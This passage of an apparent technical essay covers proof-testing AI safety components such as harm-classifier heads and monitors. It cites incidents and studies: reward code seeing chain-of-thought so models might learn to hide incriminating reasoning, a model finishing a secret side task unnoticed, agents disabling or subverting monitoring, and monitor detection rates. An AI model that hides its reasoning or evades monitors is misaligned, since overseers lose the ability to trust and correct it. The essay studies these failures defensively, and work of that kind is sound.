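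According to Analog Devices' *Safe vs Dangerous*, a failure that is safe under ISO 26262 may not be safe under IEC 61508, but the distinction between safe and dangerous failures is fairly clear for a harm head. Users complain within minutes if the head is stuck at a score of 1, because every reply becomes a refusal, but nobody complains if it is stuck at 0 and lets everything through. The faults that remain in a running system will therefore tend to be the dangerous ones.

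The analogy is limited because the faults have different causes. Bell and Main consider random hardware failures. A sensor usually works when it's new and wears out at a rate that engineers can estimate from thousands of similar sensors. An untrained head never worked, and every copy of it has the same fault. There is therefore no failure rate λ to put in the formula, running several copies doesn't help, and restoring the head to its original condition would restore the fault. This makes the first test, before anyone relies on the head, more important than the schedule afterwards, and the main reason to test again is a change to the system. Unlike a pressure surge, an attacker may also search for a way round the head, so passing a proof test means less for a monitor than for a valve.

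### What the published cases prove

Direct evidence on how often safety components fail to learn is hard to find. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) instead examines whether measurements can reveal a failure. Bajaj calls a team's measurements blind to a failure if they give the same readings whether or not the system is failing. The blindness is incidental if an available measurement would reveal the failure but nobody has deployed it, and structural if no available measurement could. A disconnected harm head is incidental, since an audit that takes one training step would find it.

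Bajaj presents four cases in which training looked normal but the model was going wrong. Three are known problems: models that exploit flaws in their reward, test questions that leak into training data, and models whose answers lose variety. The fourth is a bug in TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models with reinforcement learning. The training method penalizes the model for drifting from its original version, and it multiplies each token's penalty by a ratio of two probabilities, one from each version. Bajaj reports that, with one setting, the code instead used the average ratio over the whole response. If two tokens have ratios of 0.5 and 1.5, both get a weight of 1, so the first token's penalty is twice what it should be and the second's is a third too small.

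The bug illustrates well how a wrong gradient can look healthy, but the evidence for its effects is thin. Bajaj writes that loss and reward looked normal in affected runs but doesn't show one, and the number of affected runs is unknown. The title Bajaj cites for the fix even reads as though the fix introduced the average rather than removed it. The bug may also have had limited reach. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives a recipe for the method that uses this setting, and the recipe sets the weight of the drift penalty to zero. The bug would not have affected anyone who followed that recipe.

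Bajaj classes the bug as structural, arguing that no measurement during training could have exposed it without comparing the code with its specification. But Bajaj also lists an audit of the per-token ratios as a way to detect the bug, which would make it incidental by the paper's own definition. I would also class it as incidental, because the training code computes those ratios at every step.

The four cases add little evidence about harm heads. They show that normal curves are compatible with a serious fault, which the arithmetic of joint training already implies. None involves a safety component or shows how common such faults are. Bajaj also found that 19 of 36 public incidents (53 percent) came to light through an audit, a manual review or a complaint rather than an alert. Many of the incidents come from court documents, regulatory filings and the press, and one source is the inquiry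 into the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting software, so the percentage is weak evidence about AI systems in general.

Bajaj's proposed remedy gives each system a failure budget, such as one failure per 1,000 requests for the most critical uses, with severe failures counting for more. Only observed failures count against the budget, so a monitor that never learned to detect them would make a system look safe.

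Anthropic's risk update describes a more relevant incident. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and monitors read it for signs of misbehaviour. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to leave out the incriminating parts, so Anthropic tries to hide the reasoning from the code that assigns rewards. A technical error exposed the reasoning to that code in about 8 percent of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, mostly in computer use and office tasks. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

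Anthropic doesn't know whether the error changed how the model reasons. In one test, the model completed a secret side task undetected while writing long reasoning 3.8 percent of the time, compared with about 0 percent for earlier models, but there is no evidence that the error caused the increase. Although no component failed to learn, the case is similar because training finished normally and the monitors stayed in place, while the error in the training code may have made them less informative.

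Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a separate error had already exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning, in fewer than 0.01 percent of samples. It suggests that reading 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have caught the larger error. At that error's rate of 8 percent, the chance that 100 random samples contain no exposed reasoning is about 0.02 percent. For the smaller error, 100 samples would have had at most a 1 percent chance of finding anything. A better test for the smaller error is to alter only the reasoning and see whether the reward changes. The same test can detect an ignored component, but here the team hopes to see no change.

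Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, set out mainly to estimate how much of its agents' work OpenAI monitored and whether the agents could disable or subvert the monitoring. These problems are different from a failure to learn, because even a well-trained monitor can leave some work uncovered or be disabled or subverted.

Anthropic's update also gives good examples of testing a monitor on known bad cases. The company ran a key part of its training monitor on data from earlier research into misaligned models, and the monitor reliably detected all of it. It also detected about 90 percent of a set of realistic reward hacks often enough to count them as severe. In another test, Anthropic inserted five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day's traffic, and the second stage of its deployment monitoring surfaced four. This shows that the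 stage can detect such transcripts, but the 95 percent interval for its true detection rate runs from about 28 to 99 percent. Anthropic adds that it regularly changes the filters in this stage without measuring how many real cases the new version misses, so the result may be out of date.

### What a safety case should record

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For each component that the argument relies on, it should contain evidence that would have looked different if the component were inert. For the harm head, the record might look like this, with invented figures:

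| Record | Entry for the harm head | Repeat when |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Stops at least 80% of English requests for help with weapons | The system gets a new use |
| Versions | Checksums of head, backbone and serving code; threshold 0.8 | Anything changes |
| Learning | Gradient reached w and b at steps 20 and 2,000; saved weights differ from starting weights | The head trains again |
| Skill | Caught 178 of 200 unseen cases; AUC 0.98, against 0.61 for the best of 20 untrained copies | Head, backbone or traffic changes |
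| Effect | Forcing the gate open turned 100 of 100 replies into refusals | Serving code changes |
| Live test | Caught 5 of 5 planted cases; flagged 0 of 5 harmless twins | Every day |
| Coverage | Head scores 97% of replies; one batch service bypasses it | Every week |

The entries support different parts of the claim. Catching all five planted cases shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the head catches more than 55 percent of such cases, so a claim of 80 percent also needs the larger test. The daily cases are still necessary because they go through the deployed system, while the larger test may have run on a laptop with a different copy of the head.

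Every entry needs a third result besides pass and fail, for a test that didn't run or didn't finish. In the system Wu studied, the summary counted failed checks but ignored crashed ones, so it could report that every rule held when some checks had never finished. The test inputs should also come from real traffic where possible. Wu describes 12 tests that passed on a text format the live system never produced.

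If a component has no such record, the cautious choice is to assume in the layering calculation that it misses every case. For a system with three layers, two of which have been tested and miss one case in 10 each, the calculation then gives an overall miss rate of one in 100. A rate of one in 1,000 is justified only if tests show that the third layer also misses no more than one case in 10.

### Cost, false alarms and overlapping layers

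These checks need little computing power. A gradient audit takes about a second on a typical small model, and ten planted texts a day are a negligible share of traffic. Staff time is the larger expense. Redwood Research guesses that noticing Anthropic's reward error would have taken a few person-hours, and a fairly reliable process for preventing it a couple of person-weeks. Those are an outsider's estimates, but even several times as much staff time would cost little compared with training a large model. Reading the output needs no tools and can be among the most productive checks. In Wu's system, people found roughly 70 percent of the silent failures this way, and Wu now sets aside 30 minutes a week for it.

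The objection is stronger when there are more components, because every check is also code that can fail. One of Wu's fixes for a silent failure silently stopped about twenty scripts partway through. Wu eventually adopted the rule that removing complexity takes priority over adding protection. A team that lacks the resources to test a safety component should consider removing it, or at least stop relying on it.

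Audits also raise false alarms. Suppose 5 percent of new heads are disconnected, and an audit matches the rates torchtest2 achieved on general models, detecting 94 percent of disconnected parts and failing 6 percent of healthy models. About 45 percent of its alarms would be genuine. If only 1 percent of heads are disconnected, the share falls to 14 percent, or about one real fault for every seven alarms. Seven investigations are worth doing to find a disconnected harm head before release, especially if each takes an hour. The same rate would be a nuisance if the audit ran on every small code change, and engineers would probably start to ignore the alarms. Running the full audit once per training run and relying on planted cases in between avoids most of this problem.

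Overlapping safety layers still need to be tested individually, because the benefit of a second layer depends on finding out when the first has failed. Safety engineers use redundancy heavily and still test it. The 61508 Association's *Effects of Proof Testing* (2023) has separate sections on testing redundant equipment all at once and at staggered times. For two sensors with independent faults, each with failure rate λ and tested at interval T, the average probability that both are dead is about (λT)²/3 if engineers test them together. If the tests are half an interval apart, it is about 5(λT)²/24, or three-eighths less. With λ at 0.01 per year and both sensors tested together every year, the probability averages about 0.00003. If nobody tests them for 20 years, it averages about 0.01, some 350 times higher.

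Overlap between monitors affects which tests are urgent. If a team has shown that two monitors catch everything a third is meant to catch, a fault in the third does little immediate harm, and its tests can wait. The team can show this only by testing the first two with the third switched off. Even then, the third shouldn't count as a layer of protection until the team has tested it too.
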